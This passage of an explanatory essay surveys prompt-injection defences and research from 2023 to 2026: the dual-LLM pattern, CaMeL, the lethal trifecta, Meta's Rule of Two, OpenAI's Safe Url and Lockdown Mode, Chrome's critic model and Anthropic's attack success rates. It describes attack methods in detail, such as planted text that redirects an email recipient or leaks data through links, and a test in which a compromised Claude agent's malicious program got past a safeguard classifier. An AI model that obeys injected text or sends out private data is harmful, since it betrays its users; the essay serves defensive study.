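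1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the reply as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the worker.

The line about leek soup reaches only the quarantined model, which may add a recipe to the summary. A line asking the assistant to delete the mailbox would have no effect, because the quarantined model cannot delete anything. Willison's design lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's answer only if the controller can check that it belongs to a fixed set, such as a list of categories, because freer text might contain a second injection.

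Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The quarantined model could also write a summary that persuades the user to paste scrambled private data into a hostile website. The design treats everything the user types as trusted, including text copied from elsewhere.

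### CaMeL and Bob's document

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, described a different flaw. Willison (2025) explains the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address.

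The privileged model can plan to find the notes, extract the name and the address, fetch the document and send it, all without reading the notes. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and an attacker who has planted text in the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker. Willison's design protects the control flow (the choice and order of steps) but not the data flow (the values passed between steps).

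The DeepMind system, CaMeL (short for CApabilities for MachinE Learning), protects both. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, which models already write well. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. The steps for Bob's document are as follows.

| Step | What carries it out | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
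| Turn the request into a program | The planning model | It sees the user's request but never the notes |
| Fetch the notes | A tool | The interpreter labels the notes as a possible source of untrusted text |
| Extract the address and the document's name | The quarantined model, which has no tools | Both answers inherit the label of the notes |
| Fetch the document | A tool | The document can carry a label that lists who may read it |
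| Send the document | A tool, after a policy check | The email goes out only if the policy allows this recipient |

The attack fails when the program tries to send the document. A policy might always allow the assistant to read notes but let it send email only to trusted recipients. The interpreter traces the address to the notes, and the email goes out if the user's policy already trusts that address. Otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve it.

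CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities". Hardy used that word for tokens that authorise a program to use a file, whereas CaMeL's labels record where data came from and who may read it. In both systems, permission depends on the particular file or value, not just on the program's general authority.

According to the paper, CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents. Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 showed that a benchmark can overstate the security of a model that has learned to recognise familiar attacks. This is less of a concern with CaMeL, because its check on the recipient works the same way whatever the injection contains. Willison wrote that CaMeL was the first mitigation he had seen that claimed to provide strong guarantees, and he approved of it partly because it did not add another model to look for attacks. CaMeL may also improve privacy. The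 quarantined model's task is the easier one, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it, and the company that supplies the planning model would never see the notes.

The DeepMind researchers nevertheless said they had not solved prompt injection. Users have to write and update the security policies. If the policies are too strict, the system asks for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Willison, who had two decades of experience in application security, said even he had trouble thinking through such policies.

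CaMeL also does not stop an injection from changing the content of a permitted message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar cannot change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. Similarly, text planted in the meeting notes could replace the requested document's name with another. If Bob has permission to read both documents, every check passes and he receives the wrong one.

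CaMeL's guarantee depends on how completely its interpreter tracks influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a formal treatment of such systems, argues that tracking "rarely reaches everywhere" and gives two examples from CaMeL's restricted language. Influence can escape in simple ways. If a program sends one of two prepared messages depending on a word in an email, the email's author chooses which one goes out, even though neither message contains anything copied from the email. The paper adds that designers often relax the tracking on purpose to keep a system usable, and that these gaps are hard to audit.

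Other researchers have tried to reduce the work of writing policies. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a second model writes the policy from the user's request. The user no longer has to think about security rules, but the protection depends on whether that model interprets the request correctly. Its advantage over a model that looks for attacks is that it can write the policy before any hostile text arrives.

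### Giving up the general-purpose agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from organisations including IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, thought that general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees while they depended on the current class of language models. So they described six patterns for building narrower agents that could do useful work safely.

| Pattern | How it limits the model | What an injection might still do |
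|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Pick the wrong action, if the injection is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each file and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own file wrongly classified |
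| Dual LLM | The model with tools never sees untrusted text | Change a value that a tool uses, such as Bob's address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the content of a permitted message |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has turned it into, say, a database query | Influence the query itself |

The first pattern protects best but makes the agent least useful, while the later patterns let the agent do more with weaker protection. A customer-service chatbot built on the first pattern can direct people to the page for changing a password, but it cannot read an email and decide what to do about it.

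A design can also meet its stated aim and still give the attacker what he wants. The paper suggests map-reduce as one way to build an assistant that screens CVs. A separate model reads each CV, so a hidden sentence in one cannot affect how the assistant treats the others. But David C's dishonest applicant may only want a better assessment of his own CV, and the model that reads it can still be deceived.

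The paper's software-engineering case shows how much usefulness a developer may have to give up. A coding agent often has to read documentation that strangers wrote. In the safest version, a quarantined model first converts the documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The agent loses the explanations and examples a programmer would want. Willison, reviewing the paper in June 2025, wondered whether a harmful function name could still fit within 30 characters.

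Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten applications and usually found several possible designs for each, with different trade-offs. They do not claim that one pattern suits every product. A developer who knows in advance what an agent is for can therefore obtain their guarantees, but a company selling an assistant that does whatever its user asks has no fixed list of tasks to design around.

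### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Design patterns also don't help an office worker who connects a ready-made assistant to a mailbox, a shared drive and a web browser. For these users, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can get it to read their text can try to make it fetch the private data and send it out.

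External communication includes more than email, since a web request, an image or a link can also carry data out. A single tool may provide all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is a tool that connected assistants to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. It could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

Willison listed attacks on more than a dozen products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, wrote that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. But the companies could not protect users who combined tools themselves.

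The trifecta describes only data theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete its owner's files doesn't need to receive any data. Willison acknowledged this gap in *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025), where he welcomed a broader rule from Meta.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the trifecta and a rule for programmers who work on Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. The Chromium rule dates from 2019, according to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, and lets a piece of code combine no more than two of three risks: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's rule says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

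- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file or making a booking. Meta says an agent should not work unsupervised on a task that requires all three properties.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. Its developer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, which removes A, or run it in a test environment without real data, which removes B. To restrict C, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. An agent can also give up one property to gain another during a session. It might first search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its external connection before it opens the company's files.

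Willison liked the rule at first, but soon objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C, untrusted inputs and the power to change state, as "safe". An agent with both, he argued, can do harm even without access to anything private. The remoteli.io bot of 2022, which read strangers' tweets and published its replies, had roughly this combination. Willison admitted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

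How strong his objection is depends on how broadly one reads "sensitive systems". An agent that can spend a company's money or delete its records presumably has access to a sensitive system, and so has all three properties. Public posting is harder to count as such access. Meta promises only that its rule will help avoid the "highest impact consequences" of injection, and says it does not cover lesser ones such as misinformation in an answer. The word "safe" still overstates that limited promise.

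### OpenAI guards the exits

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explains the security of ChatGPT in similar terms. It likens injection to the manipulation of human staff and describes an established method called source-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence a system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous under that influence. For the email assistant, the supplier's message is a source and the ability to open a web link is a sink. An attack needs both, so a developer can let the assistant read the message and put safeguards on opening the link.

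OpenAI designed Safe Url to protect that sink by stopping the agent from sending private data inside the web addresses it opens. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites would not be enough, because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would stop reading them.

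OpenAI checks a link's exact address against an index of public addresses. A crawler builds this index by collecting web pages, much as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically, because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If it is missing, ChatGPT looks for another way to do the task or asks the user before opening it. Some new addresses are harmless and useful, such as an OpenAI help page's example of a link to a car-search service that reveals that the user lives in London.

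The check covers only data in the address. OpenAI acknowledges that the check does not make a page trustworthy or keep hostile instructions out of it. It also says that training leads the model to refuse most of the attacks the company knows of before the check is needed, so Safe Url is meant for cases where training fails.

Rehberger had reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023, and his Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts how long the repair took. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat in May 2023. OpenAI added a first protection that December, but Rehberger found ways around it and discovered that the Mac and iPhone apps lacked it. Stronger protection followed around August 2025. He considers the current version a significant improvement, although small amounts of data can still leak. Ordinary software can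 enforce such a check reliably, but only where developers have added it, and Rehberger warns that OpenAI's own developers may not all know about it or use it.

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which removes many of the sinks for users who want stricter protection. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can then read only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also limits or turns off images in answers, file downloads, connections to other services, Deep Research and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself. An organisation's administrators can still choose which connected apps, and which actions within them, remain available.

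OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June 2026. It described the original version as meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and unnecessary for most users. To provide a firm guarantee, the mode disables much of what makes ChatGPT an agent. A stored web page can still contain an injection that distorts the answer. The mode is designed to keep the user's data from leaving, which is a more limited goal than keeping the model from being fooled.

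### Layers at Google and Microsoft

In June 2025, Santiago Díaz and two colleagues at Google set out what they called an "aspirational framework" in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*. The paper names two main risks, harmful actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, and says that more autonomy makes an agent both more useful and riskier. One of its questions for developers is whether their agent can clearly distinguish trusted from untrusted inputs. Willison (2025), in a review with the same title, complained that the only correct answer is no and that the question implies a solution that does not exist, but the paper also states, soon after the question, that current models do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt.

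Google's plans became more concrete in December 2025, when *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the defences of the browser's new agent. The main model reads web pages and decides what to do next. Spotlighting and training are its first protections. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each proposed action and rejects any that does not serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but none of the raw web content. Parker says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design.

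Chrome's design only partly resembles Willison's, because its planning model reads untrusted text, which Willison's never does. The protected model, the critic, only reviews the planner's proposals. Parker claims that a web page cannot poison the critic directly, but a deceived planner might still propose a harmful action in terms that look harmless. The critic is also a model, so it may judge wrongly even when nobody has misled it.

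Chrome's other main layer restricts where the agent can go. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data, but an agent working across sites where the user is logged in could carry data between them. Google's design gives each task two lists, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. If the user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the agent could read the recipe site and use the grocery site but not open the user's bank. The first version tracked only the second list, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks. Chrome also limits addresses the model has written itself to known public ones, much as Safe Url does.

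Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which reduce the chance of a successful attack, and deterministic ones, which enforce a rule every time. Microsoft (2025) combines spotlighting, carefully written system prompts and a detector called Prompt Shields with limits on data access, requests for the user's consent and software that blocks known methods of exfiltration. That software is deterministic, but it can't block methods Microsoft doesn't know about. Microsoft advises other organisations to use both kinds of defence, give agents few and short-lived privileges, and expect some attacks to succeed.

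Training and firm limits on permissions complement each other. Training may prevent a false summary, which no limit on permissions would stop, and firm limits contain the damage when training fails. A long list of defensive layers can look like a guarantee when only a few of them provide one, and only for particular actions.

### How far CaMeL's ideas have spread

In an SC Media article published in or before August 2026, a writer at the security company Sophos states that no mainstream agent harness (the software around a model that runs its tools) has adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. The writer names Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot Agent, Gemini CLI and Hermes, and adds that no version of CaMeL is ready for commercial use.

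Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that most agents in production rely on a defensive prompt or a home-made list of permitted actions. In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels content by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, passes the labels on as the agent works, and checks them before each tool call. The model still proposes actions, but they run only if the framework permits them. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats CaMeL and FIDES as two versions of the same approach, which combines separating the models with tracking the data.

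Microsoft offers FIDES in a toolkit, so developers can now get this kind of protection from a large company. Each part of it is optional and protects a product only when turned on, so its availability does not show that many developers use it.

Coding agents, which make up most of the SC Media list, are an especially poor fit for CaMeL. An agent that repairs a program has to run it, read the error message and decide what to try next. In CaMeL, the planning model cannot choose the repair because it is not allowed to read the error message, and the quarantined model could read the message but has no tools to act on it. A developer could let the planner see selected information in a strict format, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for documentation, but the quality of its work would suffer somewhat.

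The SC Media article recommends simpler barriers that developers can add without redesigning the agent. They can run it in a sandbox, or keep passwords out of the model's input and have a separate program insert them when the agent uses a tool. The agent can still choose where the request goes, so a deceived agent might send the password to an attacker. The article therefore suggests tools that accept only a fixed set of parameters, with the address and the password out of the agent's reach. It found no single product that offered all of these protections.

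A test by Rehberger, which Willison reported in August 2026, supports the preference for barriers outside the model. It involved the Auto Mode of Anthropic's Claude, in which a classifier decides which of the agent's commands to allow. The classifier let a compromised agent start a malicious program. In a few runs Claude detected the program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked that command. Willison agreed with Rehberger that where an attack is possible, an unattended coding agent should run in a sandbox with restricted network access and without the user's passwords and keys. The sandbox would not have prevented the deception, but it would have left the malicious program much less to steal.

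### Whoever grants the access

If the damage depends on what a deceived model can access, the responsibility falls on whoever gave it that access. For a finished product, this is mainly the application developer, who chooses the tools and writes the rules for using them. When OpenAI sells ChatGPT or Google sells Chrome, the model developer is also the application developer, and cannot meet that responsibility by training a better model. An employer that connects an agent to its own systems shares the responsibility. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies' security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

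This division is fairer than blaming a careless prompt, because a party can remove access with certainty and test that it is gone. It is less fair when users connect the tools themselves. Willison told users in 2025 that the companies selling the models were "not going to save us" and that users had to avoid the trifecta themselves. But he had also argued that ordinary users could not reasonably be expected to notice a dangerous combination of tools. Both statements can be true, and together they suggest that a company that makes it easy to assemble such combinations owes its users more than a warning.

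The framing also implies that some products should do less than their makers would like, or should not exist. The email assistant could leave links and images out of its summaries and reply only to people already in the worker's address book, but then it could not answer a new customer unaided. If buyers want it for that, the developer has to find a person to supervise it or give up the sale.

The Sophos writer reports that companies have abandoned trials of agents because restrictions made the agents ineffective, and thinks that the features customers want create the trifecta. Developers have mostly responded by selling the broader product and making the restrictions optional. Claude Code's sandbox, Lockdown Mode and the labels in FIDES are all off by default.

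## 2025 and 2026: developers call it unsolved and differ over what that means

OpenAI's browser, Atlas, was one of these broader products. Its agent can read, click and type on web pages as its user would. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, Willison complained that the announcement barely dealt with prompt injection. On 22 October Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a long Twitter post (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*).

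Anthropic, Google and the NCSC made similar admissions over the following months, but "unsolved" could mean a research problem that might eventually be solved, a permanent risk that companies would have to manage as banks manage fraud, or a flaw in the design of today's models. OpenAI and the NCSC each combined two of these meanings.

### Statements from October 2025 to August 2026

Stuckey wanted users to be able to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague or friend. He wrote that OpenAI was still working towards that, and that attackers would spend significant time and resources trying to deceive the agent.

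On 7 November OpenAI published *Understanding prompt injections*, subtitled "a frontier security challenge". It described prompt injection as a kind of social engineering aimed at AI, compared it to phishing emails and web scams, and called resistance to it "a hard, open problem" for machine learning.

Later that month, Anthropic opened its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, to more customers and wrote that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem". It reported that 1.4 percent of test attacks had succeeded against its newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards, and added that even a 1 percent rate was a meaningful risk.

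On 8 December David C of the NCSC described the comparison with SQL injection as "dangerous" because it could lead security professionals to rely on the wrong defences. He preferred to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He also told organisations to beware of any product whose makers claimed it could "stop" prompt injection.

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expected to work on the problem for years, and said the nature of the attack made deterministic guarantees "challenging". In March 2026 it extended this comparison, explaining ChatGPT's defences by describing how companies protect staff from manipulation.

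Google took a similar position on 2 April, when Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Microsoft tells organisations to expect some attacks to succeed. Cyber Security News, in an account of Microsoft's defences, describes indirect injection as an "inherent risk" of probabilistic models.

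By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting much better results. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company said that several of its latest models, with all their safeguards on, had withstood every attack in its current test, but it still called prompt injection "a moving target".

### A research problem that may yield

Anthropic is the most hopeful of these organisations. It aims for a future in which agents can do high-value work "without significant prompt injection risk", and its test results are the best evidence that this is possible.

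In August 2025, when Anthropic first tested the browser extension, new safeguards cut the success rate of its test attacks from 23.6 to 11.2 percent. Willison (2025) called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate". By November the company was using an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Opus 4.5, 8 percent of the attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6 percent with the old ones and 1.4 percent with the improved ones. The improved safeguards also cut the rate for the older Sonnet 4 from 13.8 to 2 percent. Much of the progress that autumn therefore came from software around the model, especially classifiers that scan incoming text for attacks.

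The models improved too. By summer 2026, no attack in the original test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the additional safeguards. Anthropic retired the test and built a harder one from attacks by professional red-teamers, people who try to break a system so that its owner can repair it. The table shows the percentage of attacks reaching the model that succeeded.

| Model and safeguards | Original test | Harder test |
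|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 alone | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 1.4% | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 alone | 0% | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 with the safeguards of summer 2026 | – | 0% |

Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.5 on both tests. But the safeguards that had limited successful attacks on Opus 4.5 to 1.4 percent in the original test made almost no difference in the harder one. The comparison is not exact, because the model's settings and the grading also changed between the tests. Still, the November figure made the product look safer than it was, and stronger attacks could show that the 0 percent for Opus 5 is also too favourable.

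The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the zero covers 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper limit of the true rate is about 3/129, or 2.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This assumes the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks Claude will meet, but real attackers will look for attacks the test left out.

The zero also depends on Auto Mode, which scans incoming data and checks each action before the agent performs it. Rehberger got a malicious program past the classifier that checks actions. He was not testing the browser extension, but Anthropic says the extension approves actions with the same mechanism as its coding agent.

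Results from the security firm Gray Swan suggest that repeated attempts help an attacker less than Willison's argument about 99 percent defences might imply. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a very strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time at the first attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the figures would be

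1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 0.38 and 1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 0.99.

The measured success rate after 100 attempts is 63 percent, well below 99 percent. Attacks probably succeeded early against some targets and never worked against others, and developers could make real progress by finding out why. But that rate is still far too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

There is also some doubt about how developers should train against new attacks. Anthropic adds every attack that works to a library, which it uses to train later models and their safeguards. However, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. A library's size is therefore a poor measure of what a model has learned to resist.

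The falling success rates support the view that models will become much harder to deceive, but they don't show that a model could reliably resist attacks nobody has thought of yet, which is what Willison has asked for since 2022.

### A permanent risk, managed like fraud

OpenAI and Google now mostly treat prompt injection as a risk they will always have to manage. Payment fraud is a good precedent. Banks don't expect to abolish it, but they can offer cards because they watch for suspicious payments, limit what a thief can spend and reverse some of the losses. An agent with similar safeguards could be worth using even if attackers sometimes succeed.

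A company that runs an agent for millions of users can also respond quickly. Stuckey said OpenAI had prioritised systems that identify and block attack campaigns. Willison, usually a critic of partial defences, liked this "a lot", because OpenAI can look for new attacks across all its users. A new attack would still hurt its first victims, but it should not work for long.

Google's system is an example of such a response. According to Gavish, the company collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then reproduces and catalogues each one. It generates variants to retrain its defences and tests the retrained defences on examples left out of the training. Retraining takes time, so in the meantime Google can change the rules for links, combinations of tools and requests for user confirmation. Gavish writes that training has reduced the success rate of attacks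 on Gemini, but gives no figures.

David C also suggests recording failed tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries, so an organisation that keeps these records may notice the attack before it works.

The main difficulty with the comparison is that losses from prompt injection are harder to measure than losses from fraud. A bank can count fraudulent payments because money leaves an account and customers complain. A user whose agent recommended the wrong flat, or copied an email to a stranger, may never find out. Without a reasonable estimate of the losses, a company cannot know whether it has reduced them to a tolerable level. Some harm, such as the leak of a document, is also harder to undo than a stolen payment, which a bank can refund.

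Stuckey compared prompt injection to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when users had to learn about the danger. Willison doubted that the average user ever learned to avoid viruses. He thought efforts to stop them had gone much better on phones, whose operating systems tightly restrict what software can do. If he is right, the history of viruses supports limiting agents more than it supports teaching their users to be careful.

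### A flaw in the design of current models

Other critics attribute the problem to the way language models process text. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote in an October 2025 essay (quoted in Willison, 2025) that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" because nothing in a model marks what privileges each token has.

They argued that each proposed remedy gives attackers something new to exploit. Attackers can copy delimiters, claim a higher place in an instruction hierarchy, or deceive a second model as well as the first. An agent's memory adds to the problem. If the agent summarises a conversation that contains an injection, the summary may contain it too. If the developer clears the memory instead, the agent forgets its task.

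David C makes a similar diagnosis and uses a hardware example to show what a real fix would involve. Some ARM processors can tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the separation. Detectors, training and markers around data all try to impose such a distinction on a technology that lacks one. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), an article on an OWASP report about agents, also calls the root cause architectural.

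The best evidence for this view is the long series of defences that attackers have defeated since 2022, and Ye and colleagues' finding that role tags hardly affect how a model identifies the source of a passage. The view also explains why the weakness is so hard to remove without making models less useful, since people want models to act on ordinary language and injections are written in it. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told *Fortune* that one could call prompt injection "a feature, not a bug" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

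Schneier and Raghavan go too far when they say that every solution creates new openings for injection. CaMeL's interpreter is an ordinary program that does not follow instructions written in an email, although the system is somewhat less useful as a result. Their claim is more convincing for the model itself, and their phrase "today's LLMs" leaves open the possibility that a different kind of model could separate instructions from data.

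A design flaw is also a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed. Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 both read instructions and data as a single sequence, yet the harder test produced attack success rates of 17.6 percent for Opus 4.5 and 3.8 percent for Opus 5. Schneier and Raghavan can therefore be right about the cause while Anthropic is right that the risk is falling. David C both diagnoses a design flaw and advises managing what remains as a "residual risk".

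The disagreement is mainly about what to do before a better design exists. If prompt injection resembles fraud, a company can sell a general-purpose agent and keep improving its defences, but if it is a design flaw, the company has more reason to withhold dangerous uses. Eriksen doubted that the trade-off made sense for everyday users. David C endorsed a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's email, an assistant could then do only what the stranger was already allowed to do.

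### Is an agent like a deceived employee?

OpenAI compares prompt injection to social engineering partly because attacks have changed. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, OpenAI says an early attack could be as simple as placing a direct command to AI agents in a Wikipedia article. As models learned to resist such commands, attackers added false context and false claims of authority.

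OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a routine message about a company reorganisation, and mixed ordinary office tasks with a request to send an employee's details to an outside system. It also claimed that the reader's assistant already had permission to do this. In testing, the attack worked 50 percent of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source about a process for new employees. The user's broad request probably helped, because it made a message about employee records seem relevant. The 50 percent figure applies only to this email and this request.

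A filter that looks for suspicious commands would usually miss such an email. OpenAI argues that the filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares the agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie, so it gives the employee rules and uses software to limit how much they can refund. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls should apply to a person in the agent's position, and to build those for the agent.

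Other evidence supports the comparison, since the attacks that still work are increasingly ones that might deceive a person. Ye and colleagues found that false authority made models far more obedient, and Google's training of Gemini 2.5 protected it much better against gibberish attacks than against those written in ordinary sentences.

The Decoder called the comparison of prompt injection to phishing misleading in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, its response to the December post. It argued that phishing exploits human inattention, trust and haste, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in language models. It added that companies can train people to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its agent. In The Decoder's view, the comparison therefore shifted responsibility to users, or at least suggested that it was acceptable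 for agents to fall for scams because people do.

The technical objection is partly right. Gibberish often worked on the earlier Gemini 2.0, but it would not persuade a human clerk to hand over a passport number. Agents may also obey text that their users cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. But these differences matter less as training removes the cruder attacks.

The objection about responsibility applies better to the December post, which ended with advice to users, than to the fuller comparison in March. The March comparison puts the agent in the place of the deceived employee, and the company has to limit what the agent can do. That makes the application developer responsible, much as an employer is responsible for its refund system. Whether a company should accept an agent that is sometimes deceived depends on how often a person doing the same job would be deceived, and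 on how much damage each could do before anyone noticed.

Willison also objected to Stuckey's hope that people would trust the agent like a colleague or friend. He said he would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust, whereas an AI system "cannot be held accountable for its actions".

A limit on refunds works whether or not the employee fears being caught, but employers also rely on accountability where they can't write a precise rule. An employee who may lose her job has a reason to check an odd request with her manager, while an agent will check only if its training or the surrounding software makes it do so. Willison's objection therefore suggests that developers should often give an agent less freedom than a person in the same job, and treat OpenAI's advice as a minimum.

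Unlike people, models are also deployed as many identical copies. A fraudster who deceives one employee has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious, but an attacker who finds wording that works on a model can try it on every copy. This uniformity also helps the developer, since one update can protect every user.

OpenAI still expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, though it says this won't always be feasible or affordable. Until such a model exists, its comparison is much more useful as a reason to restrict the agent than as a reason to think that companies already know how to keep the risk within acceptable limits.

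### How much harm attackers have done

These warnings are about what attackers could do. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". In March 2026 it reported that attacks developed against ChatGPT were most often attempts to get secrets out of a conversation, and that most of those it knew of failed because the model refused. Both statements cover only attacks that OpenAI had noticed.

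Google published a study of prompt injections on the public web on 23 April 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. The study used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers first searched for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore instructions, and found mostly articles and research papers about prompt injection. They then had Gemini judge the purpose of each passage, and people reviewed the results.

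Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden requests for an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted assistants to add useful context to summaries or recommend their businesses. Others tried to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought the simple deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to succeed, and found few signs that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published.

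Google also found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The increase is hard to interpret without the page counts, since the malicious category may have been small to begin with. The search also missed most social media and could not cover private email. Because the search began with familiar phrases, it may have overlooked the persuasive attacks that OpenAI considers most effective. The study shows that people are experimenting with injections in public, but not how many agents obeyed them.

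Google expects attacks to grow in both number and sophistication. It argues that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that agents are now more valuable targets because they have more access, while AI makes attacks easier to prepare.

OWASP's 2026 report on agents seems to describe a more serious situation. Help Net Security writes that the 2025 edition listed plausible threats, whereas the new one cites breach reports, vendor warnings and entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. But some of its most striking examples are not clearly prompt injections, because malicious software can do the same kind of harm without manipulating a model. In March 2026, people downloaded a compromised version of LiteLLM, a component of many agent systems, nearly 47,000 times in three hours. In another case, the makers of a tool for agents published 15 harmless versions before adding a line that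 stole data.

OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of risk for agents, but this shows where an injection could contribute, not how often one did. The number of security warnings about a product doesn't measure attacks either. Claude Code had 22 warnings in the period covered and the workflow platform n8n had 57, but a warning records a flaw somebody found, and researchers find more flaws in products they examine closely.

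Researchers have shown that serious attacks are possible. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an indirect injection take data without any action by the user. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that Check Point Research bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode through the part of the software that displays web page previews. OpenAI fixed the flaw. Cross also attributes to IBM an estimate that a breach from prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, but this figure does not measure how many breaches there were.

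*Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, an SC Media article by a Sophos writer, describes the threat as "still mostly theory" because the best-known examples are researchers' demonstrations. The writer says no company has yet had a widely understood catastrophe. Sophos sells security products, so it would have little reason to play down the danger.

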